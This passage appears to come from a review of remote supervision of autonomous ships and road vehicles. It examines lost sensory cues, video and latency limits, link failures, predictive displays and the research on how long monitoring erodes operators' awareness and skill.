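Some of the problems had little to do with missing sensory cues. In the collision scenario, the operator thought he could handle the problem himself and later admitted, "I called the captain late". The captain then had to make the final decision about events he had not been following.

Four people took the operator's role, one in each scenario. A sample of this size is likely to reveal common problems but can easily miss rarer ones. If a flaw would affect half of all operators and four people each encounter it once, there is a 94 per cent chance that it will affect at least one of them. If it would affect only one operator in 20, the chance falls to 19 per cent. The trials also give only a very rough idea of how often a problem would occur. If one operator in four misses an alarm, the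 true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 80 per cent.

The main weakness is that nobody ran the same scenarios with the same mariners on a ship's bridge, and a larger sample would not have fixed this. Man and colleagues acknowledge that the participants had little training, some of the software was unfinished, and the alarms came late. Any of these could have caused the confusion, even if the missing motion and sound had no effect. The mariner who could not feel the waves noticed that he was missing this cue, but we don't know whether feeling them would have changed what he did.

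Other evidence from ships is scarce. Saghafian and colleagues found only eight empirical studies that met the criteria for their review. One of them, a 2018 study also led by Man, again looked at people monitoring six cargo ships. It found that radar, electronic charts and onboard cameras reduced awareness and slowed decisions when designers moved them ashore without adapting them. The MUNIN mariner had asked for cameras, among other things, but participants in this study had them and still had difficulty verifying information. On a bridge, an officer can check this equipment against the view from the window, so its good record at sea does not show that it is sufficient by itself.

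### Judging a road from relayed video

The most direct experiments on road vehicles come from Mutzenich and her colleagues. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021), ten licensed British drivers used their own computers to watch eight silent clips from a real drive. After each clip, they said aloud what had been happening and what would happen next. The researchers kept the questions broad to learn what people take in without being told what matters.

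The viewers described the road, the traffic and their own supposed manoeuvres in detail, but not always correctly. One believed the car was going "a lot faster than 30 mile per hour", which the researchers count as a mistake because their driver had kept to the speed limits. The same viewer reported that a car had flashed its lights when it had not, and another described a second roundabout that did not exist. One viewer said he had indicated before passing some parked cars. The clip could not have shown this, so he seems to have inferred it from what drivers normally do.

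A few viewers did not mention an abandoned refuse lorry on the verge, whose driver might have been walking on the road ahead. They may have missed it, or seen it and not thought it worth mentioning. One participant reported 90 per cent less than another, so the method partly measures how talkative people are.

Half of the clips each person watched included a rear view in the corner of the picture. The rear view had no clear effect on what the viewers reported. One viewer said it helped him remember more once he had worked out what it was, while another hardly looked at it.

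Mutzenich's thesis tests the rear view more rigorously and also tests sound. She analysed the answers of 94 drivers who each watched 16 clips, some with a rear view, some with road noise, some with both and some with neither. After each clip, they answered three questions, one for each level of situation awareness, and they got about half right overall. Scores were slightly but reliably lower with the rear view, and sound made no difference.

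Remote drivers may still need mirrors and microphones. Mutzenich deliberately chose questions that viewers could answer from the silent forward view, to make the comparison fair, so the added rear view and sound had little chance to help but could still distract. The rear view also covered a corner of the main picture. In the one clip with a car horn, people who could hear it scored higher. One clip is weak evidence, but the result fits an earlier experiment cited in the thesis, in which people in a simulated driving task noticed a car approaching from behind sooner when a warning horn also came from behind.

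The score of about half is also hard to interpret. Mutzenich had adjusted questions that proved too easy or too hard in a pilot study, so the score partly reflects her choice of questions. More importantly, we can't say how much the viewers lost by watching remotely, because nobody answered the same questions from the driver's seat.

The viewers also watched without driving. Some earlier research found that people remember hazards better when driving, but other research found that drivers spot hazards more slowly than people who watch a video. UKRI's *Situation awareness during the live operation of remote vehicles* describes a Royal Holloway project that aims to study people controlling real vehicles remotely, partly because much current research relies on simulation.

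### Narrow and flat pictures

Video can also distort what it does show. Schrank and colleagues cite an experiment by Darken and colleagues (2001) in which people observing a place remotely by video did poorly at keeping their bearings and identifying objects. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) describes an operator at a 2002 robot rescue competition who turned his robot's camera to look at something more closely and forgot to turn it back. He thought he was looking straight ahead when the camera was pointing 90 degrees to the left, and he drove the robot into the crowd. A driver who looks left can feel that their head has turned, but the robot's operator had only the picture, which looked much the same whichever way the camera pointed.

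Distance is also hard to judge through a screen, because objects can look smaller than they would through a windscreen. If a camera takes in 60 degrees of the road but the monitor fills only 30 degrees of the operator's field of view, objects near the centre of the picture appear at about 46 per cent of their normal size. A car 20 metres ahead then looks as small as one 43 metres away would through a windscreen. An operator can get used to this, but has to adjust again whenever the lens zooms or the screen changes.

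A narrow view also removes some of the best evidence of speed. If a driver looks straight ahead, a point on the kerb sweeps across their view at a rate of

v sin²θ / x

where v is the car's speed, x is the sideways distance to the kerb, and θ is the angle between the point and the direction of travel. The rate is highest directly alongside the car, at 90 degrees. A 60-degree camera cuts off the view at 30 degrees to either side, where the rate is only a quarter as high. We might therefore expect remote viewers to underestimate speed, yet the viewer who misjudged the 30 mph clip made the opposite mistake. Mutzenich and colleagues think that video can distort the sense of motion, and that speed is hard to judge without the push of the seat and the feel of the tyres.

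Video from a single camera also lacks the depth that people get by comparing the views from their two eyes. This depth cue weakens with distance. If someone's eyes are 6.5 centimetres apart and can detect a difference of a 180th of a degree between their views, they can tell which of two objects two metres away is closer if the gap is about 6 millimetres. At 100 metres, the gap has to be about 15 metres. Flat video is therefore a handicap for someone guiding a forklift under a pallet, but it makes almost no difference to judging the distance of the wooden boat a nautical mile away, because a lookout aboard would also have to use other cues, such as the boat's apparent size.

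### Can a remote operator know more than the crew?

Remote operators may also get information that people aboard do not normally have. A study of remote forklift operation in Mutzenich's thesis found that using different video feeds to extend what people see was a strength. This makes sense because the load can block a forklift driver's view, and a camera can show what is behind it. Mutzenich and colleagues' review also describes systems that combine cameras with laser measurements for an all-round view, and others that replay what happened shortly before a vehicle asked for help. At sea, a thermal camera might show the two people in the wooden boat at night, when a lookout would see nothing and the hull returned hardly any radar echo.

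A ship with a crew can carry a thermal camera too, so a fair comparison gives the crew and the remote operator the same equipment. The crew then have everything the operator has, as well as the window and the moving deck. None of the studies described here makes that comparison. Comparing an operator who has the best sensors with a crew who have only a window shows only that the sensors are useful. With equal equipment, the operator may still do better in some respects, for instance because a quiet office makes it easier to study several pictures at once, but this is an advantage in working conditions and only weak evidence about the quality of the information.

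Some remote work also depends little on the missing senses. Schrank and colleagues tested their workplace for remote assistance on 34 people with engineering backgrounds, using three routine scenarios in a simulator. The participants rated their awareness as sufficient even while also doing a memory task. Self-ratings can't capture what people miss without knowing it, but the result is plausible because an assistant helping a stationary car does not need to feel its speed or the grip of its tyres. The result is much weaker evidence about someone steering a car in traffic.

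Whether a sensor can replace a cue depends on what the person was using the cue for.

| Missing cue | Possible replacement | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Feel of speed or slope | Speed or tilt reading | Very little, if the operator checks it |
| Lookout's view at night | Thermal camera | The colours of other ships' lights |
| Peripheral vision | Cameras all round | A reason to look at the right picture |
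| Engine sound | Microphone or vibration sensor | The attention to listen to six ships |
| Smell | Smoke and gas detectors | Warning of anything they were not built to detect |
| Feel of a ship's swing | Rate-of-turn reading | Timing by feel, with eyes free for the channel |

Sensors work well when the operator already knows what to check and has time to read the result. A rate-of-turn indicator measures a ship's swing more precisely than any captain can feel it, and in open water that is all a supervisor needs. Sensors are worse at replacing cues that people notice without looking for them. A smell of burning makes an engineer look for a fire that nobody had suspected, while an extra reading on the twentieth panel helps only if someone looks at it or has already set an alarm on it.

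The cues people use for continuous control are the hardest to replace. A captain entering a harbour can feel the ship swing while watching the channel, but a remote operator has to look away from the channel to read the rate of turn. Added sound, vibration or virtual reality might restore some of this, but only if the sensations are synchronised with the ship's movements.

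## Delay, limited bandwidth and lost connections

A remote operator sees events a moment after they happen, and the operator's commands take effect a moment after they are given. "Latency" can mean either delay or their sum, so a latency figure is useful only if it is clear which is meant.

### Where the time goes

*Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on remote driving and gives example delays for each step between the camera and the operator's screen. A camera running at 30 frames per second takes 17 to 33 milliseconds (ms) to capture an image. Compressing the image takes 17 to 50 ms, sending it 25 to 50 ms, decompressing it 17 to 32 ms and displaying it about 44 ms. In total, the image is between 120 and 209 ms old when it appears.

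The return path is faster because a steering command contains very little data. It takes about 32 ms to send, and the car's sensors and actuators add roughly 50 ms. The full round trip takes 200 to 290 ms, and the network accounts for little more than a quarter of that. A faster network would help, but most of the delay comes from cameras, video software, screens and steering motors.

This total of 200 to 290 ms does not include the operator's reaction time, which is at least 200 ms and often much longer. A driver in the car also needs time to react, so the total is the delay that remote operation adds.

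### How far the vehicle travels

During any delay, a vehicle covers

distance = speed × delay

and 50 km/h is 13.9 metres per second. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who remotely assist their self-driving vehicles. The latency figures they gave appear in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The distances in the table apply the formula to them.

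| Company and figure | One-way delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 ms | 2.1 m |
| Waymo, assistants overseas | 250 ms | 3.5 m |
| Motional, vehicle to assistant | 300 ms | 4.2 m |
| Motional, assistant to vehicle | 80 ms | 1.1 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.8 m |
| May Mobility, usual range | 100–140 ms | 1.4–1.9 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 6.9 m |
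| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 4.6 m |

The companies supplied these figures themselves. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published them in a report and announced at its release that he would introduce a bill with standards for latency, among other things. Most of the figures are averages, which hide the long delays that matter most. Waymo describes its 150 ms as a median, so half of its transmissions take longer. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

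The senator's letter had also asked for the time from a vehicle's request for help until a person begins to deal with it, which is a longer interval than most companies reported. Figures of 100 or 200 ms can only describe the connection delay, since nobody can pick up and understand a request that quickly.

### Steering with a delay

Researchers first studied the problem with mechanical arms. *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963) measured how long people took over a simple handling task when the arm responded up to 3.2 seconds late. A follow-up, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965), found that most operators spontaneously adopted a strategy Ferrell called "move-and-wait". They made a short movement, stopped until they could see its result, and then made the next one.

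This strategy makes the work slow but predictable. If a task takes T seconds without delay and the operator has to stop N times, it takes roughly

T + N × (d + r)

seconds with a round-trip delay of d and a reaction time of r before each new movement. A ten-second task with five stops, a three-second delay and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds would take 26 seconds. The habit also seems hard to suppress. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, people guiding a robot arm along a path began to move and pause in the early trials, and the experimenters had to impose a time limit and a pace to stop them.

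A remote driver can't stop a car in traffic after every movement of the wheel to see its effect. Suppose the driver sees the car drifting left and steers right. The picture shows no change for a third of a second, so the driver steers further right. By the time both corrections appear, the car is swinging too far right, and the driver steers left, again too much. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) describes this pattern of oversteering and repeated correction.

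The distance a vehicle travels during a delay does not show how much the delay destabilises steering. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026), software steered a simulated car at 30 km/h using delayed video. It completed every route with a delay of 150 ms but fewer than half at 225 ms, although the car travels only about 60 centimetres in the extra 75 ms. Delaying the commands as well made the failures worse. The software could not adapt its settings, so the sharp limit is specific to that software, but people who steer by watching the road face the same kind of instability.

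People adapt to delay mainly by slowing down. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people drive a simulated robot along a course with commands delayed by up to 500 ms. Speed and accuracy fell significantly between 200 and 300 ms. Chen and colleagues suggest a maximum delay of 400 ms because neither speed nor brain activity changed significantly beyond that point. That limit seems too high, since accuracy had already fallen by 300 ms, and ten people are too few to show that nothing more changed.

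How much delay people can tolerate depends on the task. Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues (2019), in *Teleoperation*, tested 28 people in a driving simulator with delays of 0, 150 and 300 ms in each direction. In a slalom between pylons, 150 ms made them drive more slowly and turn the wheel further, and at 300 ms they also left the lane more often. When they parked at about 4 km/h, the delay made no significant difference. The Senate report cites this experiment as evidence that 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. That is a fair reading of the slalom results, but the 300 ms applied in each direction, so the round-trip delay was 600 ms.

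*Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) shows how easy it is to misread such figures. The researchers added 100 or 300 ms of delay to a driving simulator, then found that it already took 413 ms to show the result of turning the wheel. Their 25 participants were therefore driving with a total delay of roughly 500 or 700 ms. At the longer delay, participants made more steering corrections and crashed about 2.3 times as often, but crashes were so rare that the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 7.6.

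Kamtam and colleagues summarise the research in a scale: delays below 170 ms matter little, operators can adapt to delays of up to 300 ms, driving becomes difficult beyond that, and it is nearly impossible above 700 ms. The people in Trautmannsheimer's simulator still drove at around 20 km/h with a delay close to 700 ms. The scale is a reasonable warning to designers, but it is unsuitable as a safety standard because it combines studies that measured delay over different parts of the circuit and at different speeds.

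Many researchers also think that a varying delay is harder to handle than a constant one. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites several earlier studies suggesting this. Drivers can learn to compensate for a constant delay by steering a fixed amount of time early, but if the delay keeps changing, the same movement seems to produce a different result each time. Neumeier and colleagues could not confirm that varying delay is harder, but their comparison is weak because they tested constant and varying delays on different roads.

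Engineers can make a varying delay constant by holding back the images that arrive early. If images arrive between 100 and 300 ms late, the software can show each one 300 ms late. The driver then has the longest delay all the time.

### Advice to a stationary car

Most of the companies that answered the senator do not let their remote staff drive. Tesla does, at up to 10 miles per hour, so the car travels at most about 4.5 metres during each second of delay. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, only a US-based team that deals with crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped Waymo car.

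A car waiting behind a lorry covers no distance during the delay, however long the delay is. There is no swing to correct, and an assistant who takes ten seconds to understand the street will hardly notice another quarter of a second. The Senate report acknowledges that no research has established how much latency would make remote assistance dangerous.

While a stopped vehicle waits for a remote assistant's advice, other traffic keeps moving. A car approaching at 50 km/h covers 3.5 metres during a 250 ms delay and 139 metres while the assistant thinks for ten seconds, so most of the advice's age comes from thinking time. "The lorry is unloading and won't move" will probably still be true when the advice arrives, but "the oncoming lane is clear" may not be. The vehicle should rely on the assistant for facts that are unlikely to change in that time, and check the others itself immediately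 before it moves.

The companies say that their vehicles do this. Zoox told the senator that its robotaxi would not follow guidance based on outdated pictures if the guidance conflicted with reality or was unsafe, and May Mobility wrote that its vehicle can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. The Senate report casts doubt on such assurances, citing a Waymo car in Austin that illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. Any such check is also limited because a vehicle asks for help when it cannot interpret something, so it can't reliably tell whether advice about that thing is wrong.

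### What fits through the connection

Uncompressed video from one full high-definition camera at 30 frames per second takes about 1,500 megabits per second. In the remote-driving studies that Kamtam and colleagues reviewed, 4G phone networks carried 3 to 8 megabits per second for each user. Software therefore has to compress the video to between a 190th and a 500th of its original size, and any additional cameras have to share the same connection.

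Engineers can save data by reducing the resolution, but small objects such as the wooden boat may then shrink to a pixel or two.

A lower frame rate keeps each image sharp but makes the images less frequent. At 30 frames per second, a car doing 50 km/h moves 46 centimetres between images, and at 10 frames per second it moves 1.4 metres. Each image also stays on screen until the next one arrives, so 10 frames per second can add as much as 100 ms to the delay.

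The remaining choice is to send fewer views. Leaving out the side cameras keeps the video of the road ahead sharp and frequently updated, but the operator will not see a cyclist alongside. Some designs instead keep full detail only around objects the software classifies as important. This saves a lot of data but blurs the objects the software has failed to recognise, which a remote operator most needs to see.

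People are fairly good at noticing a blurred picture. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues report that people in an experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) noticed the loss of quality at a compression level that did not yet slow their reactions. In Trautmannsheimer and colleagues' own simulator, an extra 300 ms of delay left average speed within 2 km/h of the best condition when the video ran at 2,000 kilobits per second. When it ran at only 500, people drove significantly more slowly than in the best condition, which is a sensible response to an obviously bad picture.

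### The frozen picture

Video can also be sharp and complete but out of date. If it freezes, a remote driver will notice fairly soon because the road stops moving, but a remote assistant helping a stationary car may not notice at all. An empty junction looks the same in live and frozen video, so the assistant may send the car into traffic that arrived after the last image.

A blank screen is safer than a frozen picture because the remote assistant knows that they can't see what is happening, so they will wait or report a fault. They may mistake a frozen picture for a live one and act on it. This mistake is easiest to make when only part of the display has failed, for instance when one camera has stopped while the map, the clock and the other cameras continue to update.

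To measure how old each image is, Khalil and Kwon's software writes the time into a small block of pixels in every frame before sending it. The receiving computer compares this time with its own clock, and the controller can brake if the images are too old. The two clocks have to agree, because a difference of 200 ms between them makes every image look 200 ms older or newer than it is.

Blanking the screen at every brief interruption would irritate a human operator and remove information that is still useful, such as where the parked cars were. A better display might keep the last image, turn it grey and print its age across it in large digits.

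### When the link fails

The vehicle first has to detect that the link has failed. Usually, both ends exchange short messages at regular intervals, and the vehicle assumes the link is lost if none arrives for a set time. According to Kamtam and colleagues, a 4G connection takes an average of 40 ms to switch from one mast to the next. A vehicle that reacted to every gap of that length would keep stopping for no reason. But a remotely driven car that waits one second before reacting will travel nearly 14 metres at 50 km/h with nobody steering.

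The British Standards Institution recommends that an automated vehicle be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself when it loses its connection. Aurora (2026) told the senator that its trucks do something similar if a remote assistant fails to respond for any reason, for example by pulling safely off the freeway. This makes the connection much less critical, as long as the vehicle can complete the manoeuvre without help. According to the Senate report, that the vehicle can do so is an assumption, since it may have called for help precisely because it could not work out what to do.

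Relying on a minimal risk condition also assumes that stopping is safe. A car that stops on a railway crossing, in the fast lane or across the entrance to a fire station creates a new danger, and without a connection nobody can tell it to move. A power cut may put out traffic lights and shut down phone masts at the same time, so that many cars need remote help at once but cannot request it.

Ships show the difficulty more clearly, because a ship keeps drifting after its engine stops. The MUNIN project's designers decided that a ship that lost contact should stop. Porathe argues in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* that the right action depends on where the ship is. In mid-ocean, with no other vessel within 30 nautical miles, it might as well hold its course and wait for the connection to return. In a busy lane of the English Channel, it should check for traffic, leave the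 lane, then anchor or hold its position while it broadcasts a recorded warning by radio. This plan is better than just stopping, but it requires the software to assess the situation correctly while no one can correct it.

When the connection returns, the operator must find out what the ship did in the meantime. Commands the operator sent before the failure may also still be queued in the network. A turn to starboard that made sense five minutes ago could be dangerous now, so the ship should discard any command older than a set limit.

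### Predicting the present

A predictive display compensates for delay by calculating where the vehicle is now. It takes the last reported position, speed and heading, adds the effect of the commands the operator has sent since, and draws the result over the video. By Motional's figures, the picture is 300 ms old and a new command needs another 80 ms to arrive. At 50 km/h, the display should therefore draw the car's outline 5.3 metres ahead of its position in the picture, because that is where the car will be when the command arrives.

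In a study by Dybvik and colleagues, 57 people drove remotely with a delay of 700 ms and scored about 20 per cent higher for driving performance with a predictive display than without one. Kamtam and colleagues caution that predictive methods get worse as the delay grows or becomes more variable.

The display can predict the movement of the operator's own vehicle well because the software has a record of the commands on their way to it. It has much less information about other road users. If a car ahead starts braking at 6 metres per second squared just after the camera captured it, a prediction that assumes constant speed will misplace it by 43 centimetres after 380 ms and by 12 metres after two seconds. Prediction also cannot show a pedestrian who stepped into the road after the camera captured the image.

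*Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024) points out that predictive displays change what operators see but not how they control the vehicle. Another approach is to have the operator draw a path for the vehicle to follow, which brings the job closer to supervisory control and so makes it more tolerant of delay.

Porathe proposes that the remote operations centre run an exact copy of the ship's control software and feed it the same data as the original. Given the same inputs, the two should make the same decisions. If the link fails, the copy continues from the last known situation and shows the operator what the ship is probably doing. It might also receive the positions of nearby vessels from other ships and coastal radio stations.

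The simulated copy could predict a planned turn that simply extending the ship's course would miss. But it has no data on what the ship's sensors have detected since the gap began. Suppose the ship, travelling at 12 knots, detects a fishing boat just after losing contact and turns 30 degrees to avoid it. The copy has no data about the boat, so it holds its course. Five minutes later, the real ship and the simulated one are about half a nautical mile apart.

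Porathe expects the simulation to go out of date quickly and intends it only for short interruptions. He developed the concept at his desk because pandemic restrictions prevented interviews with future users, and he reports no test of it. An experiment would need to check whether operators remember that they are watching a simulation, because a moving picture of a ship that is no longer there would be even more convincing than a frozen one.

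## What long monitoring does to understanding

A supervisor ashore can lose track of a ship because nothing has gone wrong for a long time, even with a sharp picture, a fast link and all sensors working. Slides from 2000 by SA Technologies, Endsley's consultancy, divide the difficulty into detecting that a system has failed and understanding its state. An alarm may alert the operator to a failure within a second, but the operator may still not know what led up to it.

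### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She wrote mainly about process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft.

Her argument starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator gets whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

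Taking over requires manual skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, but after months of only watching, they may keep overshooting as a beginner does. If that happens, they can't tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Takeovers also tend to happen when the plant isn't running normally, so they require more skill than ordinary manual work.

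The operator also has to know how the plant works, and people forget what they don't use. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, skills that later generations would not have. Operators also need to know the plant's current state, which takes time to learn. In manual plants, they would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over without warning doesn't have that knowledge at the start.

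Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so operators can't be relied on just to watch and call for help. An automatic alarm has to monitor the system instead, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

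The last step in Bainbridge's argument applies even to an operator who never gets tired. The company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The operator therefore can't check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", because if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to assess them.

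She concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on training. Simulators can provide practice, but only for faults that somebody has thought of. She also suggests letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift. At one plant she knew, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch to manual control.

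The paper bases its argument on other people's studies, with no experiment of its own, and does not treat people as the weak part of the system. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further, arguing that specialists try to suppress the variability in how people work, although few of their solutions would function without it.

### Five causes that look alike

Suppose a supervisor, three hours into a watch, fails to notice that a ship's engine is slowly overheating. The failure could have several causes, which call for different remedies. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, distinguish lapses of vigilance, complacency, loss of awareness and the decay of manual skill.

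Vigilance is the ability to keep detecting rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26 per cent in the second. Their performance declined quickly, but they still caught nearly three in four. When watchers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, they kept up their performance.

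Complacency means checking a machine less than its reliability justifies. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues (1993) gave people several flying tasks at once while automation managed the engines. People whose automation had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, compared with about 82 per cent when the reliability kept changing. When watching the engines was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures. Tiredness can't explain these differences. People with a lot to do direct their attention where they think it will be useful, and a machine that has behaved consistently doesn't seem to need much of it.

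Passive processing can affect even a person who is alert and suitably suspicious. Following decisions takes less thought than making them, which is why a passenger may be unable to retrace a route that the driver remembers. Similarly, a supervisor may agree to each course change without clearly understanding the overall plan, and the same could happen to someone approving a software agent's actions one by one.

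Poor feedback is a fault in the equipment. The autopilot on the China Airlines 747 masked the failing engine, an example of what Bainbridge calls camouflage. She would prefer automation to fail obviously, although people often praise systems that degrade gracefully.

A decline in skill mostly shows up after the operator takes over. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less automation than usual. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Bainbridge worried about both kinds of skill, and these results suggest that the mental kind is the greater concern.

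A half-hour break would help a supervisor with poor vigilance, but not one who trusts the engine too much or whose display hides the temperature.

### When the expert system failed

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris tried to find out what causes the loss of awareness. People made decisions in a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach a recommendation. In one such task, from an experiment the pair had run two years earlier, people read that they were running late with only four gallons of petrol, then chose between a freeway, a two-lane highway and a main road.

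The 1995 experiment compared five arrangements. People made the decisions alone, received recommendations from an expert system, approved the system's choice before it took effect, could veto a choice that would otherwise take effect, or left every decision to the system. The system then failed, and they had to decide for themselves.

People who had been relying on the system took longer to decide after it failed, and those who decided slowly also tended to have low situation awareness. Full automation did more harm than arrangements that kept people involved in the decisions.

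People using the automation perceived the basic facts (level 1) about as well as those working without it, but they understood less of what the facts meant (level 2). If their attention had lapsed, they should have missed the facts as well, so Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. They reached this explanation largely by elimination, since nobody can observe passive processing directly.

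A remote operations centre that checked its supervisors' awareness by asking only for the readings would miss the part that suffered most in this experiment. A supervisor might correctly report a ship's position, speed and heading without knowing why it slowed down ten minutes earlier.

### The better it works, the worse it fails

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As automation increased, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness got worse, and so did performance after a failure. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information.

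Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails and how well people recover. In an invented example, a crew steering by hand has one serious accident in 10,000 hours. Automation cuts accidents in routine operation to one in 50,000 hours but fails once every 1,000 hours, and the crew recovers from 95 per cent of these failures. Overall, there is one accident in about 14,300 hours, which is safer than steering by hand. If poor awareness lowers the recovery rate to 90 per cent, there is one in about 8,300 hours, which is less safe than steering by hand.

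Individual experiments give less consistent results than the average suggests. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students remove coloured boxes from a screen before they reached its centre, using ten different levels of automation. The students removed the most boxes when they made the decisions and the computer helped carry them out, and fewer when the computer also helped devise the strategy. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), the two researchers' account of this work, reports that people recovered worse from failures when they had no part in carrying out the actions. Yet awareness was higher when the computer chose between the options, so poor recovery and poor awareness evidently don't always go together.

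The trials in the 1997 report also lasted only ten minutes each, and Mackworth's watchers had barely started by then. Short experiments can show how handing over decisions affects people, but they reveal little about the effects of several hours of uneventful monitoring.

### The nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the lumberjack effect would appear in real, complicated work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported that when licensed nuclear operators worked in realistic control-room simulations, raising the degree of automation did not produce the expected pattern of better routine work and worse awareness.

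In the title of a reply published the same year, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues called the work "no proper test of the lumberjack effect". They have a point, because the effect is about losing help that people have come to depend on. Testing it requires automation that clearly improves routine work, followed by a failure that people have to handle. If changing the automation makes no measurable difference to routine work, there is little reason to expect people to handle a later failure worse.

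Studies with professional crews also tend to be small, because licensed operators are scarce and their time is expensive. An experiment in which ten crews each work with both low and high automation would detect a drop in awareness of half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a medium-sized effect, only about 29 per cent of the time. Failing to find a trade-off in a few crews is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

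Jamieson and Skraaning's objection to the laboratory work still applies, though. They later argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* that researchers treat automation failures too simply. In many experiments, the automation stops or gives a wrong answer, and one person has to respond. In a control room, part of a system may malfunction while the rest keeps working, and several people with procedures and years of training discuss what to do.

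### Students and professionals

The mental skills of Casner's professional pilots had faded, which is a reason not to dismiss the laboratory results just because many of them came from students. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots tracked a target and monitored a display by hand while a computer did some or all of the targeting. They responded faster to the monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release a weapon than when the computer did all the targeting.

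Only some findings from students carry over to professionals. *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft* (Endsley and Kiris, 1993) tested 45 Air Force pilots and 45 students. Each person saw an expert system's confidence in its advice as a percentage, a bar, a rank or a word such as "high", or did not see it at all. Both groups decided fastest when they saw words, but they used the information differently.

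Laboratory experiments probably exaggerate the damage to understanding in one respect, because their participants are inexperienced. A student who learned the task that morning has little knowledge to fall back on when the automation fails. But they probably understate complacency, because volunteers usually suspect that something will go wrong before they go home, while a supervisor ashore may go months without a serious failure.

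The nuclear results are a reasonable guide to what a trained crew can do with one plant it knows well. In a remote operations centre, though, one person may watch six ships, and an employer might hire people who have never worked at sea. Such a supervisor could resemble the student volunteers more than the reactor crews, at least for the first few years.

### What distance adds

Boredom is common among people who oversee vehicles from a distance. When the US Air Force surveyed the crews of its Predator drones in the 2000s, most reported being moderately to totally bored. Mary Cummings and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, had 30 people supervise a group of simulated uncrewed vehicles for four hours with very little to do. The person who performed best also paid the most attention, but some other top performers were distracted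 about 30 per cent of the time.

Distraction may have helped these people stay alert, or the task may have been too easy for it to matter. Either way, time spent looking at a screen is a poor measure of how well someone is supervising. The experiment also had no comparison group aboard a vehicle, where people also get bored on long flights and night watches.

In *On factors affecting autonomous ships operators performance in a Shore Control Center*, Ramos, Utne and Mosleh (2018) reviewed the literature and found that authors repeatedly raised four concerns about overseeing ships from shore: information overload, situation awareness, skill degradation and boredom. A supervisor of six ships can experience both boredom and overload if three empty hours are followed by several alarms at once. The review collects other authors' expectations and does not measure how often these problems occur.

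Distance may make long monitoring worse. A change in the engine's sound can rouse a drowsy officer aboard, whose own safety is also at stake. But distance also makes some remedies easier. A remote operations centre could rotate its supervisors every half hour, an interval supported by Mackworth's results, while a small ship in mid-ocean lacks the crew to do so.

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether touch could make up for some of what a screen leaves out. The 18 participants in the experiment were students and research staff at Cranfield University, aged 24 to 35. Each person monitored a simulated autonomous car and a simulated drone using four camera views, a vest that vibrated to show where hazards were coming from, or both. The screens were off when participants used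 only the vest.

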